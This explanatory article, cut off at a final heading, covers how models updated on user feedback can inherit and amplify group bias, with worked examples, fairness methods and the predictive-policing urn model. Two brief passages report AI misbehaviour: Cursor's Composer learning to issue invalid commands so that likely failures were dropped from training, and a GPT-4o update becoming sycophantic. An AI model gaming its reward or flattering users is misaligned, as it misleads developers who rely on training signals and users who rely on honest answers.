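# How learning from user feedback can amplify bias, and what group-by-group testing and expert audits do about it

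## What it means for a model to learn from its users, and for a bias to grow

A machine learning model learns its behaviour from examples. Its developers collect data, adjust the model's internal numbers (its weights) until its outputs fit that data, and release it. Many companies now continue training after release, using new data on what users click, rate, correct, skip or abandon. Continual learning is the general term for repeatedly updating a deployed model on new data.

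User data is cheap and plentiful, and it reflects what people really do with a product. But people can only react to what the current model shows them, so a music service learns nothing about whether a listener would have liked a song it never played. This creates a feedback loop, in which a model's outputs change the data that developers use to train or test the next version. If the current version serves one group of people slightly worse than another, the loop can carry that disadvantage forward and sometimes enlarge it.

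### The update cycle

Cursor, which makes AI tools for programmers, describes one such cycle in unusual detail in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues. The company serves the current version of its coding model, Composer, to customers and records how they respond. It converts the responses into rewards, numbers that mark behaviour as good or bad, and adjusts the model's weights to make well-rewarded behaviour more likely. It then tests the new version for regressions. If the results are good, the new version goes live and starts generating the next batch of data. Each cycle takes about five hours.

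A small mistake in that process shows how much depends on which data is kept. Composer does part of its work by issuing commands to other software, for example to read a file. Cursor at first discarded every training example in which the command was invalid. Discarded examples carried no penalty, so Composer learned to issue invalid commands on tasks where it was likely to fail, although Cursor had never rewarded them. Cursor fixed the problem by counting invalid commands as failures.

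For recommender systems, the software that picks which items each user sees, *Inherit4Rec* (2026) gives the general form of an update:

*C*ₜ₊₁ = U(*C*ₜ ; *B*ₜ₊₁)

Here *C*ₜ is the current model together with the state of its training, *B*ₜ₊₁ is the newest batch of clicks, views and purchases, and U is the training procedure that turns one version into the next. The notation doesn't show that, in a live product, the batch depends on an earlier version of the model, because users could click only on what that version showed them.

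### Which products learn from users, and how often

Some products do not learn from their users because their models are frozen, meaning the weights stay the same until the maker replaces the model. Medical devices are the clearest case. Manufacturers generally lock the model once regulators have authorised it, according to Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues (2026), in *AEGIS*, and by June 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared or authorised more than 1,500 AI devices. The FDA lets manufacturers get a plan for future changes approved in advance, but few have done so. Patryk Dabek and colleagues found that 43 of the 794 devices the agency authorised from 2023 to 2025 (5.4%) had such a plan, according to Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*. In the European Union, manufacturers often sell a static model because of the cost of a fresh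 assessment, according to *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*.

Developers have tended to retrain chatbots periodically. OpenAI launched GPT‑4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, in May 2024 and released five major updates to it over the next year. The April 2025 update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company withdrew that update within days because the model had become too flattering.

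Recommenders update far more often. *GenPage* (2026) reports that Netflix trains its homepage model every day, starting from the previous day's version and using a mix of new data and a sample of old data, with a larger retraining at longer intervals. The recommender in the *OneReason Technical Report* (2026) also trains daily, on users' interactions from the same day. According to *TAGR* (2026), Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform, continually trains its live-stream advertising model in small batches and serves more than 400 million people a day with it. Yandex Music updates its model the most often of these. Its new model receives fresh weights every ten minutes, and the median delay between a listener's action and an updated model is 45 minutes, according to the *Sona Technical Report* (2026).

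Updating a model more often doesn't necessarily make a bias grow faster, because each update changes the model less. But it leaves people less time to notice the bias, and nobody can review a model by hand when it changes every ten minutes.

### Explicit and implicit feedback

Explicit feedback is a rating, correction or comment that a user gives on purpose. In *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026) inspected 40 popular products with features that generate text or images and found that 32 collected explicit feedback, most commonly with a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down. Many then offered a menu of reasons for the rating. The menus always covered the quality of the output, such as accuracy and tone, but only sometimes covered bias, harm or offensive content. A user who notices that a system treats people like them badly may therefore find no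 option that fits, and the company may receive only a thumbs-down, or nothing.

Implicit feedback is behaviour, such as clicking, continuing or leaving, that the developer treats as a judgement. Cursor tracks whether a suggested edit stays in the customer's code and whether the customer's next message sounds dissatisfied. Yandex Music learns mainly from plays and skips, with an occasional like, and the *Sona Technical Report* says that people mostly listen while doing something else. The model receives the fraction of each track that was played, which is the same whether someone enjoyed the whole song or left the room while it played to the end.

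### Inheriting, amplifying and compounding a bias

To tell whether a bias has grown, an evaluator has to choose a number to track it, called a bias statistic. One example is the share of cooking images that a model labels as showing a woman. Often the statistic is a group disparity, which is the difference between demographic groups in error rate, quality or another outcome.

Writers use "the model amplifies bias" to mean several things, which an invented example can help separate. Suppose that human markers give the top mark to 30% of native English speakers and 20% of pupils who are still learning English, and that a company trains a scoring model on those marks. A model that reproduces this disparity of 10 percentage points has inherited the bias. If the model instead gives the top mark to 31% of native speakers and 18% of learners, the disparity is 13 points, and the model has amplified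 the bias in a single training run. The bias compounds over more than one run, when the model's marks enter the next training set and the next model starts from a disparity of 13 points instead of 10.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE the Gap*, measure amplification with a simple subtraction:

BiasAmp = disparity in the model − disparity in the data

In the example, BiasAmp is 13 − 10 = 3 points. A value of zero means the model passed the disparity on unchanged, and a negative value means it narrowed the disparity. Wang and colleagues also show that BiasAmp is exactly the sum of two gaps between the groups, one in wrong upgrades and one in wrong downgrades. If the model wrongly upgrades 3% of all native speakers' answers to the top mark but only 1% of all learners' answers, the first gap is 2 points. If it also wrongly downgrades 2% of all native speakers' answers and 3% of all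 learners' answers, the second gap is 1 point, and the two add up to the 3 points of amplification.

BiasAmp compares each model with that model's own training data, so in continual learning it can miss bias that compounds from one model to the next. If four successive models each learn from the marks of the one before and each add 3 points, the disparity grows from 10 points to 22, but BiasAmp is 3 every time. Detecting the compounding requires a fixed reference, such as the original human marks.

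Amplification in a single run occurs with real data. Wang and colleagues used eighth-grade answers to five questions from the California Science Test, each with roughly 200,000 responses that human raters had scored 0, 1 or 2. To imitate questions with little data, they trained on 1% of the training portion, or about 1,400 answers per question. BiasAmp was between 0.0073 and 0.0156, which means the model widened the existing gap in top marks by 3.4% to 9.0%.

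The study's explanation is that training minimises the average error over all examples, so each group influences the weights in proportion to its share of the data. High-scoring English learners wrote less than 1% of the answers, so the model learns mostly from native speakers what a good answer looks like. This is plausible, but the experiment only partly supports it. Adding 20 real top-scoring answers by English learners lowered BiasAmp on three of the questions, barely changed it on another and raised it slightly on the last, and results varied a lot between runs. The study also describes a possible loop in which low marks discourage learners and make their good answers even rarer, but does not test it.

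Language models also seem to amplify bias. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) reports that studies typically find stronger biases in the models' outputs than in the training data or in the people who wrote it. Some biases, such as a preference for machine-written text over human text, may not come from the data. The paper also proposes that bias could compound through people's decisions. In hiring experiments, participants who worked with a moderately biased system adopted its racial preferences almost exactly. Decisions like theirs can then end up in later training data, although that step is an inference and not a result of the experiments.

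### Five kinds of loop

*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) distinguishes static bias from dynamic feedback effects. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) sorts feedback loops by the part of the system that a decision changes, and simulates each kind in a toy recommender. The simulated platform has 1,000 users in two groups and a single item, such as a video. Each user has a true interest in the video between 0 and 1. In most of the simulations, group 1 is more interested, averaging 0.7 to group 2's 0.3. A model predicts each user's interest from past clicks and is not given the user's group. The platform shows the video to users whose predicted interest exceeds 0.5, and retrains the model after each round.

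In a sampling loop, a model's decisions change who its users are. In one example, users who did not get the video left, newcomers came more often from whichever group was larger, and group 2 shrank from 504 users to 89 over 10,000 steps.

An individual loop changes the people themselves. Each recommendation raised a user's interest and each omission lowered it, until the two groups' interests polarised.

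A feature loop changes the record a model uses as input, here the history of clicks, without changing the person. In the simulation, this loop removed a bias present at the start.

In a machine learning (ML) model loop, decisions determine which examples reach the training data. The platform could observe reactions only to videos it had shown. Its prediction error for group 1 soon fell to nearly zero, while its predictions for group 2 stayed poor for much longer. These predictions eventually improved because random noise led the platform to show the video to a few members of group 2.

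An outcome loop changes the result that the model predicts. Showing the video raised the chance of a click by 20%, and withholding it lowered the chance by the same amount. The model came to overestimate group 1's interest and underestimate group 2's, each by about 0.2, and these errors persisted. It predicted clicks accurately, but clicks had become a bad guide to what people wanted.

Feedback can reduce bias as well as amplify it. *The Gold in Bias* (2026) defines "feedback loop bias" as an amplifying mechanism, in which upvotes and downvotes reinforce the biases a model already has, but in Pagan and colleagues' feature loop the bias shrank. The loop started with two groups whose true interest was the same, 0.5 on average, but with records that understated group 2's interest by 0.2. Because every round added new and accurate information about what users liked, the faulty starting record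 counted for less and less, and after 50,000 steps the measurement bias was close to zero. In the outcome loop, the platform also kept collecting data, but the error never went away because the recommendations had distorted the clicks.

All of this comes from one imaginary item and invented settings, so the effect sizes can't be applied to real platforms. The classification is more useful because it shows, for example, that freezing a model stops only the loops that run through its training data. A frozen recommender can still drive users away, change their tastes or distort their records. Real systems can also contain several loops at once. A loan decision can affect the applicant's finances, credit score and chance of repaying, as well as who applies next time and whose repayments the lender can observe.

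A bias can grow in a deployed product when people stay silent or leave without giving feedback, when data exists only for the cases the system selected, when model output is reused as training data, or when the model is optimised for ratings. The main countermeasures are test sets divided by demographic group, adversarial testing on unusual cases, and audits by people with professional knowledge of the field.

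## Whose feedback reaches the training data: people who do not respond and people who leave

Most people who use a product never rate it. Google's programmers have an AI assistant in the company's own coding software, with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons for every answer. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, analysed nine weeks of use by 372 of these programmers. They found ratings in 2% of conversations and on 0.6% of all messages.

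A group disparity arises when the people who respond differ from those who don't, or when people whom the product serves badly stop using it. A low response rate alone does not create one, because a random 0.6% would still represent everyone.

### Who gives feedback

Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024), in *Constraining Participation*, surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023. They recruited through social media, forums for active users and Prolific, a website that pays research participants, and looked for people who had submitted feedback. Of the respondents, 76% had used the thumbs buttons and 29% had written a comment, but because of how they were recruited, these figures can't be applied to ChatGPT users in general. The respondents were mostly young (78% were aged 18 to 34) and 63% were men. They were also early adopters, since only about one US adult in seven had used ChatGPT that spring.

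Within the sample, use of the thumbs buttons had no significant link with age, gender or region. Daily ChatGPT users were more likely to rate answers, but the link between frequency of use and rating was weak (Cramér's V of 0.17, on a scale from 0 to 1). Written comments also had no significant link with age or gender, but they varied with region (0.19) and were more common among people who had used AI or data science tools before (0.15).

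The tests found no links with age or gender, but this is weak evidence that none exist. Only 12 respondents were 55 or older, and because respondents were chosen for having given feedback, the sample contains few people who never do. The tests also left out ethnicity and language. Even if demographics have no direct effect, groups that use ChatGPT less often or have less experience with AI will still supply less feedback per person.

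Some users give no feedback because they don't know they can. This was true of 27 of the 78 respondents who explained why they had not given any, while only one was dissatisfied and thought feedback would change nothing. Those who wrote comments mostly wanted to contribute to AI development or to say something about their own use of the product. Social or ethical concerns were the least common of the listed motives, so a company that waits for users to report bias may hear little about it.

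Public voting sites show clearer skews. On Arena, visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and can vote for the better one. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) points out that the resulting data depends on who chooses to use the site and who then chooses to vote. The French government runs a similar site, and *compar:IA* (2026) reports that its users tend to be already interested in AI or digital tools. Publicity through schools and institutions has reinforced that tendency.

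*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) describes an open dataset with contributions from more than 13,000 volunteers. It reports that their median age was 26 and that 89.1% identified as male, although those figures may come from a survey of only some of them. The skew shows how far self-selection can go, but volunteers for a public project differ from customers of a commercial chatbot, so the figures don't show how often different groups of customers give feedback.

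### Correcting for unequal response rates

When groups respond at different rates, the feedback underrepresents those who respond less. Suppose a chatbot has 100,000 users, 80% in group A and 20% in group B. In a given week, 5% of group A and 1% of group B rate one answer each. Group A supplies 4,000 ratings and group B supplies 200, so group B makes up 20% of the users but provides only 4.8% of the feedback.

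Now suppose that 90% of group A and 60% of group B are satisfied, and that the people who respond are typical of their group. Overall satisfaction is then 84%, but 88.6% of the raw ratings are positive because so few come from group B. A model trained on these ratings would also learn mostly what group A likes.

The standard correction, which statisticians call post-stratification, gives each rating a weight:

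weight = group's share of users ÷ group's share of ratings

Each rating from group A gets a weight of 0.84, and each rating from group B gets 4.2. The weighted ratings are 84% positive, which is the true figure. In training, the company would multiply each example's loss (a measure of how wrong the model was) by the same weight. Group B would then have 20% of the influence on the model instead of 4.8%.

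Reweighting makes group B's 200 ratings count for more, but it adds no information about what the rest of the group thinks. The estimate of group B's satisfaction still has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points either way. If group B had responded as often as group A, it would have supplied 1,000 ratings and the margin would be 3 points. The extra weight also makes the results less precise, because a few unusual people can change the model a lot. Reweighting is possible only if the company knows which group each rating came from, and many companies don't collect that information.

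### When silence depends on satisfaction

The correction also relies on responders being typical of their own group. Suppose satisfied and dissatisfied members of group B respond at different rates, while the group's overall response rate stays at 1%. Group B's true satisfaction is 60% in every row of this table, and group A is unchanged.

| Satisfied members who respond | Dissatisfied members who respond | Ratings from group B | Group B's apparent satisfaction | Overall satisfaction after reweighting |
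|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 120 up, 80 down | 60% | 84% |
| 1.5% | 0.25% | 180 up, 20 down | 90% | 90% |
| 0.5% | 1.75% | 60 up, 140 down | 30% | 78% |

If dissatisfied people mostly don't respond, the 30-point disparity disappears from the data and group B looks exactly as satisfied as group A. If they respond more often than others, the disparity looks like 60 points. The weights are the same in all three cases because they depend only on how many people responded.

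More ratings of the same kind would not solve this. For each group, the company observes two numbers, the count of ratings and the count of positive ones. From these it needs to work out three: the share of people who are satisfied and the response rates of satisfied and dissatisfied people. For example, 180 positive ratings out of 200 fit a group in which 90% are satisfied as well as they fit the second row of the table.

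Survey researchers call this problem non-ignorable non-response. In *Countering Non-Ignorable Nonresponse in Survey Models with Randomized Response Instruments*, Bailey (2025) explains that weighting does not fix it. Bailey's alternative randomly assigns something that changes how likely people are to respond without changing what they think. A chatbot company could, for instance, press a random sample of users harder for a rating. If the extra people who responded in group B were much less happy than those who respond unprompted, the company would know that unprompted ratings understated the group's dissatisfaction.

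In *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) simulated how large the error can be, using 20,000 chatbot answers that GPT-4 had already scored, about 62% of them as good. They sorted the answers by topic, dropped about half because they fitted no clear topic, and simulated users who rated only some of the rest. When response rates varied only by topic, reweighting by topic came within 0.2 percentage points of the true share of good answers. When dissatisfied users were also up to ten times as likely to respond as satisfied ones, the raw ratings were off by 36 points and the reweighted ratings by 25. The groups in this simulation are topics, but the same arithmetic applies to groups of people.

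Morandi and Viswanathan reduced the error to 8 points by adding assumptions about how people respond. They assumed that satisfied users typically respond about 7% of the time and that dissatisfied users are about two and a half times as likely to respond. The plausible range was still wide, from 38% to 72%. The test also favoured their method, because 7% is exactly the midpoint of the range from which the simulation drew its response rates. When satisfaction had no effect on who responded, the extra assumptions made the estimate worse, with an error of 12.5 points, so a company that guesses wrongly about users who don't respond can do more harm than one that only reweights.

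Another option is to infer feedback from the messages of people who never press a button. Nam and colleagues used a language model to judge whether each programmer's next message sounded pleased or annoyed. This gave a positive or negative signal on about 8% of messages, more than 13 times as many as the buttons did, and most of the signals were negative. Human readers agreed with the model's label in 75% of the cases they checked. The study did not compare groups of users, so it does not show whether the model detects annoyance equally well across dialects or in polite complaints. If it doesn't, the feedback will still be skewed, but toward users whose annoyance is easier for the model to detect.

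### Recruiting raters deliberately

A company can also choose its raters instead of waiting for volunteers. This deals with part of the problem in the table, because a paid participant who has agreed to rate every answer must still give feedback after a bad one.

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) used Prolific to recruit 1,500 people born in 75 countries for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. Prolific's members live mostly in Europe and North America, so the researchers set up separate studies for 33 countries and gave each world region a similar quota. For the UK and the US, they recruited samples of about 300 people matched to the census by age, gender and ethnicity. Participants held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models on subjects of their choice and rated the answers. The dataset links each rating anonymously to a profile of the person who gave it, so researchers can check whose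 preferences the data contains.

The study then tested how much the choice of raters affects everyone else. The researchers repeatedly drew panels from the US and UK samples, let each panel pick the model it rated highest, and measured how well that model suited the wider population. Smaller panels more often picked a model that suited people badly. In the US, panels of 100 men chose models that suited the population less well than those chosen by panels of 100 people drawn from the whole sample.

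Panels of 100 white Americans made choices that suited the whole population slightly better on average than the choices of mixed panels, but suited non-white people less well. A company that looked only at average satisfaction would have preferred the all-white panels.

A larger and newer study suggests that age may deserve more attention than it usually gets. For *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) recruited 23,404 people in the UK and the US across 22 demographic groups, had them compare 28 models, and weighted the results to census figures. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 places for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. One model, Magistral Medium, ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those aged 55 or over. In the UK, it ranked second in the younger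 group and tenth in the older one. A volunteer panel with a median age of 26 would probably have missed that older people rated the model lower. All three researchers work for Prolific, which recruited the participants, so they have an interest in showing that recruitment matters, though they have released the data for others to check.

Deliberate recruitment still leaves gaps in who is represented. PRISM contains only English speakers and over-represents people who are white, Western and educated, and both projects reach only people who sign up for paid online studies. Both also compared finished models, so they show that the choice of raters affects which model wins, but not whether balanced raters keep a disparity from growing over repeated updates.

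### When dissatisfied users leave

People who stop using a product give no feedback, explicit or implicit. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, showed mathematically how the loss of these users can turn a small disparity into a large one. Their example is a speech recogniser that makes more mistakes with some accents. Speakers with those accents get discouraged and leave, the next training set contains fewer of them, and the next model makes even more mistakes with their speech.

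Their model tracks the number of users in each group from one round of training to the next:

*λ*ₖ(*t*+1) = *λ*ₖ(*t*) × *ν*(*R*ₖ(*t*)) + *b*ₖ

Here *λ*ₖ(*t*) is the expected number of users from group *k* in round *t*, and *R*ₖ(*t*) is their average loss. The retention function *ν* gives the fraction who stay, which falls as the loss rises, and *b*ₖ is the number of newcomers.

Suppose that 1,000 people from each of two groups join every round, and that the fraction who leave equals the model's error rate for their group. A group with a 10% error rate will settle at 10,000 users, because at that size 1,000 leave and 1,000 join each round. A group with a 20% error rate will settle at 5,000. If the model never changed, the groups would stay at those sizes. But if the company retrains it on current users, the second group now supplies a third of the data instead of half, so training gives less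 weight to that group's errors. The group's error rate rises, and a larger fraction of its members leave.

A study of Google's coding assistant gives some support to the idea that dissatisfied users leave. Nam and colleagues compared how annoyed programmers sounded over four weeks with whether they used the assistant at all in the next four. Those who sounded more negative were less likely to return, but the correlation was weak (0.15). The real relationship may be stronger, because the study included only people who had sent more than ten requests and so left out anyone who gave up almost at once. The study did not look at demographic groups.

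### Why an even split can be unstable

The process can start even when the groups are equal in size and the model serves them equally well. Hashimoto and colleagues show this with a simple model that offers every user the same number, *θ*. One group wants −1 and the other wants +1. A user's loss is the squared distance between *θ* and the number they want, and the fraction who stay is e^(−loss). With equal groups, the average loss is lowest when *θ* is 0, which gives every user a loss of 1 and keeps 37% of each group.

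If the +1 group falls by chance to 49% of users, the number that minimizes average loss moves to −0.02. The +1 group's loss rises to 1.04 and the other group's falls to 0.96, so 35.3% of the +1 group stay, compared with 38.3% of the other group. After equal numbers of newcomers join each group, the +1 group makes up 48.9% of users. The gap from an even split has grown by about a tenth in one round, and at that rate it would double in about seven rounds.

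Whether a small imbalance grows or fades depends on two opposing effects. Retraining moves the model towards the larger group, while newcomers, who arrive equally from both groups, pull the shares back towards even. The instability condition compares the strength of the two. In the example, a group's loss rises by about 0.04 for each percentage point of users it loses, which is a rate of 4. The imbalance grows if that rate exceeds a threshold:

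threshold = *K* × (1 − *ν*) ÷ |*ν*′|

*K* is the number of groups, *ν* is the fraction of users who stay, and |*ν*′| is how steeply that fraction falls as the loss rises. Here the threshold is 2 × 0.63 ÷ 0.37, or about 3.4. Since 4 is above this threshold, the even split is unstable, and the model drifts until it fits one group exactly and gives the other no weight.

Whether the even split is stable depends on the retention function and the loss. If the fraction who stay were e^(−2 × loss), the threshold would be about 6.4 and the even split would be stable, because most users would leave every round and equal numbers of newcomers from each group would replace them. If the loss were the plain distance instead of its square, no retention function could make the split stable. The number that minimises the average loss would then be the median, which jumps to the larger group's preference as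 soon as that group has 51% of the users.

The two groups' needs also conflict in the example because the model has only one number to serve both. A model flexible enough to serve both well could help one group without making the other worse off, and its rate would be close to zero. How far the result applies to a large modern system therefore depends on how much its users' needs conflict.

Hashimoto and colleagues also simulated a classifier that drew a straight line to separate two kinds of data point, for two groups of users. Training at first found a line that worked well for both groups, but the line that was best for either group alone was no better than chance for the other. Each group began with 1,000 users and gained 1,000 per round, and users left in proportion to the error rate. Random fluctuations gave one group slightly more data, and retraining favoured that group. On most runs,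 the other group's accuracy fell quickly after about 300 rounds, and by round 500 that group supplied almost none of the data.

Reweighting to current user shares would not prevent this, because those shares have themselves drifted. A company could instead hold each group's weight at a fixed target, such as the group's share of the population the product is meant to serve. In the example with −1 and +1, equal fixed weights would keep the model at 0 no matter how many people left, and the groups would return to equal size. But the company would again have to know who belonged to which group.

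### Protecting a group without knowing who is in it

Hashimoto and colleagues proposed distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), a training method that needs no group labels. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over the data as it stands. DRO minimises the average loss under whichever reweighting of the data, within a set limit, makes that loss highest.

This protects a group even if nobody has identified it. Suppose the group makes up 20% of the data. Multiplying the weight of its examples by five and setting all other weights to zero would leave only that group in the dataset. If the limit allows this reweighting, the worst-case loss is at least as high as the group's average loss. Training that lowers the worst-case loss therefore lowers an upper bound on the average loss of every group of that size or larger.

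The company still has to choose the smallest group share, *α*, that it wants to protect. The limit on how far the weights may move from the original data must then be (1/*α* − 1)². This is 16 for a 20% share and 9,801 for a 1% share, so protecting very small groups means guarding against far more extreme reweightings.

In practice, the method sets a cut-off, *η*, and minimises the average of

(loss − *η*)², counting only examples whose loss is above *η*

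With a cut-off of 0.5, an example with a loss of 0.4 counts for 0, one with a loss of 0.7 counts for 0.04, and one with a loss of 1.5 counts for 1. Training therefore concentrates on the examples that the model handles worst. If a minority group is getting poor results, many of those examples will come from that group.

In the simulated classifier, DRO kept accuracy at about 80% for the group that ordinary training had lost. In a separate test, DRO classified one group with 75% accuracy even after the researchers shrank it to 1% of the data. They proved that the method keeps a group's share of users above the chosen minimum in every round, provided its loss stays low enough, but they acknowledge that this condition is hard to verify in a real system.

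### The autocomplete study

To test DRO with people, the researchers built a tool that suggests the next word as someone types. They trained it on tweets in two dialects, which they call African-American English and Standard-American English. They used five mixes of the two, ranging from 10% to 90% African-American English, and trained two versions of the tool on each mix, one with ordinary training and one with DRO.

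Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, completed 1,000 assignments. In each, a worker retyped ten tweets in one dialect with help from one version of the tool. The worker then rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5 and said whether they would use the tool for their own writing. The researchers used the answers to estimate how satisfaction and retention depend on the training mix, and put those estimates into the retention equation.

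For African-American English, median satisfaction was 3.7 with ordinary training and 4.0 with distributionally robust optimization (DRO), and retention rose from 0.7 to 0.85. Both fell slightly for Standard-American English. Judging from the workers' comments, one reason for the gain may be that they cared more about whether the tool could complete slang than whether it could complete common words.

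Real people gave the ratings, but each retyped tweets in an assigned dialect. Someone retyping another person's tweets may not care about the suggestions as a speaker of that dialect would. The long-run results, including users' departures over successive rounds, were simulated from answers to a yes-or-no survey question because a live experiment would have cost too much. The study is therefore decent evidence that DRO can improve a product for a neglected dialect in a single round of training, but weaker evidence that the improvement would last over repeated updates.

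Hashimoto and colleagues advise against using DRO for high-stakes decisions such as loans, criminal justice and admissions. DRO protects whoever has a high loss, and those people may not belong to a group that has suffered discrimination. They may be the hardest cases within a group that does well overall. A lender with a legal duty to treat particular groups fairly would still need to measure those groups directly.

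The other weakness they describe, which matters especially for user feedback, is that DRO can give bad data the same extra weight as examples from a neglected minority. An attacker could exploit this by submitting strange examples that the model predicts badly, and accidental clicks and careless ratings can have the same effect. Older methods for making models robust discard unusual examples as errors, which risks discarding the minority too. In 2018 the researchers left open whether one algorithm could both protect unknown groups and resist bad data.

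## Learning only from what the system chose to look at

A system's own decisions can also leave gaps in its feedback. A lender finds out whether people repay only if it lends to them. A company that hires with software learns how well its recruits work but, as Pagan and colleagues point out, nothing about the applicants it turned down. This is called the selective labels problem because labels, the outcomes a model learns to predict, exist only for the cases that an earlier decision selected.

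A system that learns only from the cases it selects corrects errors in a group's favour but keeps errors against it. Suppose a lender approves any group of applicants that it expects to repay at least 80% of the time. It expects 90% from group A and 70% from group B, but the true rates are 70% for A and 90% for B. The lender approves group A, sees 30% of the loans default and corrects its estimate. It never lends to group B, so it gets no repayment data that could correct its estimate for that group.

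Real lenders judge individuals, so some members of group B would get loans. But those people would have unusually strong applications, so the lender would learn little from their repayments about the rest of the group. Testing the model on past loans would not expose the error either, because those records include only people the lender approved.

### PredPol and the Oakland simulation

Researchers have studied this problem most closely in policing. PredPol, a US company, sold software that divides a city into boxes 500 feet square and predicts which ones have the highest risk of crime in the next shift. The software borrows its method from the study of earthquakes, where one shock makes others nearby more likely. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, give the predicted rate for area *r* at time *t* as

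*λ*ᵣ(*t*) = *μ*ᵣ + the sum, over past recorded crimes in the area, of *θω*e^(−*ω* × time since the crime)

Here *μ*ᵣ is the area's background rate. Each recorded crime raises the prediction by an amount that depends on *θ*, and the increase fades at a speed set by *ω*. The formula includes neither race nor where officers were, so it cannot distinguish an area with many crimes from an area where many patrols produced the same records.

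In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) ran this algorithm on drug crimes recorded by police in Oakland, California. For comparison, they estimated where drug users lived by combining a national health survey with a synthetic population, which is a statistical imitation of the city's residents. The estimated rate of drug use was fairly even across the city, but police records showed about 200 times as many drug arrests in two mostly non-white, low-income areas as in the places outside them.

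When Lum and Isaac ran the algorithm for every day of 2011, it targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was roughly equal. The algorithm inherited this disparity from the records. To test for a feedback loop, they assumed that police would record 20% more crimes wherever the algorithm sent them, and added those crimes to the data for the following days. The algorithm then predicted with increasing confidence that most crime would occur in the places it had already targeted.

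Critics objected that PredPol did not predict drug crime and that its customers used crime reports, not arrests. In *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, published by HRDAG, a group that analyses human rights data, Lum replied that the Oakland records included reports as well as arrests. The researchers had chosen drug crime because health surveys offered a measure of it independent of the police. Lum also argued that the loop would appear even if their map of drug use were wrong. That is true, but the loop depends on the extra 20%, which the researchers assumed rather than measured.

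### The urn model

Ensign and colleagues explain the loop with a simple model. A police force has one officer and two areas, A and B. An urn holds a red ball for every recorded crime in A and a black ball for every recorded crime in B. Each day the officer draws a ball at random, puts it back and patrols the matching area. If the officer finds a crime there, he or she adds another ball of that colour to the urn. The share of red balls is both the force's estimate of A's share of crime and the chance that the officer goes to A the next day.

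Suppose the two areas have the same true crime rate, and the urn starts with 6 red balls and 4 black ones. The officer goes to A 60% of the time and is equally likely to find crime on a visit to either area, so on average 60% of the new balls are red. The urn already has that proportion, so the new balls don't correct the estimate towards an even split. Early chance results move the proportion up or down, but each new ball matters less as the urn fills, and eventually the proportion settles.

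The place where it settles is a random draw from a beta distribution, a standard distribution for proportions:

long-run share of patrols in A ~ Beta(red balls at the start, black balls at the start)

When the urn starts with 6 and 4 balls, the average result is 60%, and about two-thirds of results fall between 45% and 75%. A longer starting record makes the outcome more predictable without making it more accurate. The two Oakland areas with the most drug records had 609 and 379. If their true rates were equal, an urn that started with those numbers would still almost always send between 57% and 66% of patrols to the area with more records, indefinitely.

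Suppose a patrol finds a crime 10% of the time in A and 11% of the time in B. B should get 52.4% of patrols (11 ÷ 21). Even if the force starts with that split, 54.8% of new balls will be black. B's slightly higher rate counts twice, because the officer finds more crime per visit there and also visits more often. As the share of black balls rises, so does B's share of patrols, until B gets them all. Ensign and colleagues prove that this happens with probability 1, as long as the urn starts with at least one ball of each colour.

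That result describes the very long run. In this urn, A's record grows roughly as the 10/11 power of B's, so from an equal start B's record would have to grow about 2,000-fold before B received even two-thirds of the patrols. The drift is faster when the rates differ more, or when the software drops old records so that new ones make up more of the total. PredPol trained on a limited window of past data, and Ensign and colleagues imitated this by giving every ball a 1% chance of disappearing each day. They used the estimates of drug use to set the rates for the two Oakland areas at 3.69 and 2.82 incidents a day. In 1,000 simulated days, the urn converged on sending 100% of patrols to the area with the higher rate, when the correct share was 56.7%.

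### Adding reports from residents

Police also learn about crimes when residents call them, and those reports arrive wherever the officer happens to be. Let *x* be the share of patrols that go to Oakland's busier area. If reports and patrol discoveries have equal weight, and both follow the true crime rate, the two areas add new records in these proportions:

busier area: 3.69 × (1 + *x*)

other area: 2.82 × (1 + (1 − *x*))

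In each line the first 1 stands for residents' reports, which do not depend on patrols, and the term after it stands for what patrols find. The urn settles when the busier area's share of new records equals its share of patrols:

*x* = 3.69(1 + *x*) ÷ [3.69(1 + *x*) + 2.82(2 − *x*)]

The solution is *x* = 0.599, so the busier area ends up with about 60% of patrols. Its correct share is 56.7%, and it would get 100% if the data came only from patrols. The starting record no longer affects the result.

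The remaining error is larger when crime rates differ more between areas. Ensign and colleagues also compared the busier area with one they picked at random. The random area had 7 past records to the busier area's 609, but an estimated 2.36 incidents a day. The same equation gives the busier area 66% of patrols, when 61% would be correct. They note that this is a problem for predictive policing, because a forecast is useful only when places differ.

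An error of 3 to 5 points is small next to the original problem, but the calculation assumes that residents everywhere report the same fraction of crimes. Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021) dropped that assumption in *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*, using a simulation based on surveys of crime victims in Bogotá, Colombia. Predicted hotspots shifted from high-crime districts with few reports to districts with medium or high crime where victims reported more of it. Using reports can therefore weaken the patrol loop but add the kind of bias that unequal response rates cause in product ratings, and a neighbourhood can end up with too few police or too many.

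### Correcting for where the police went

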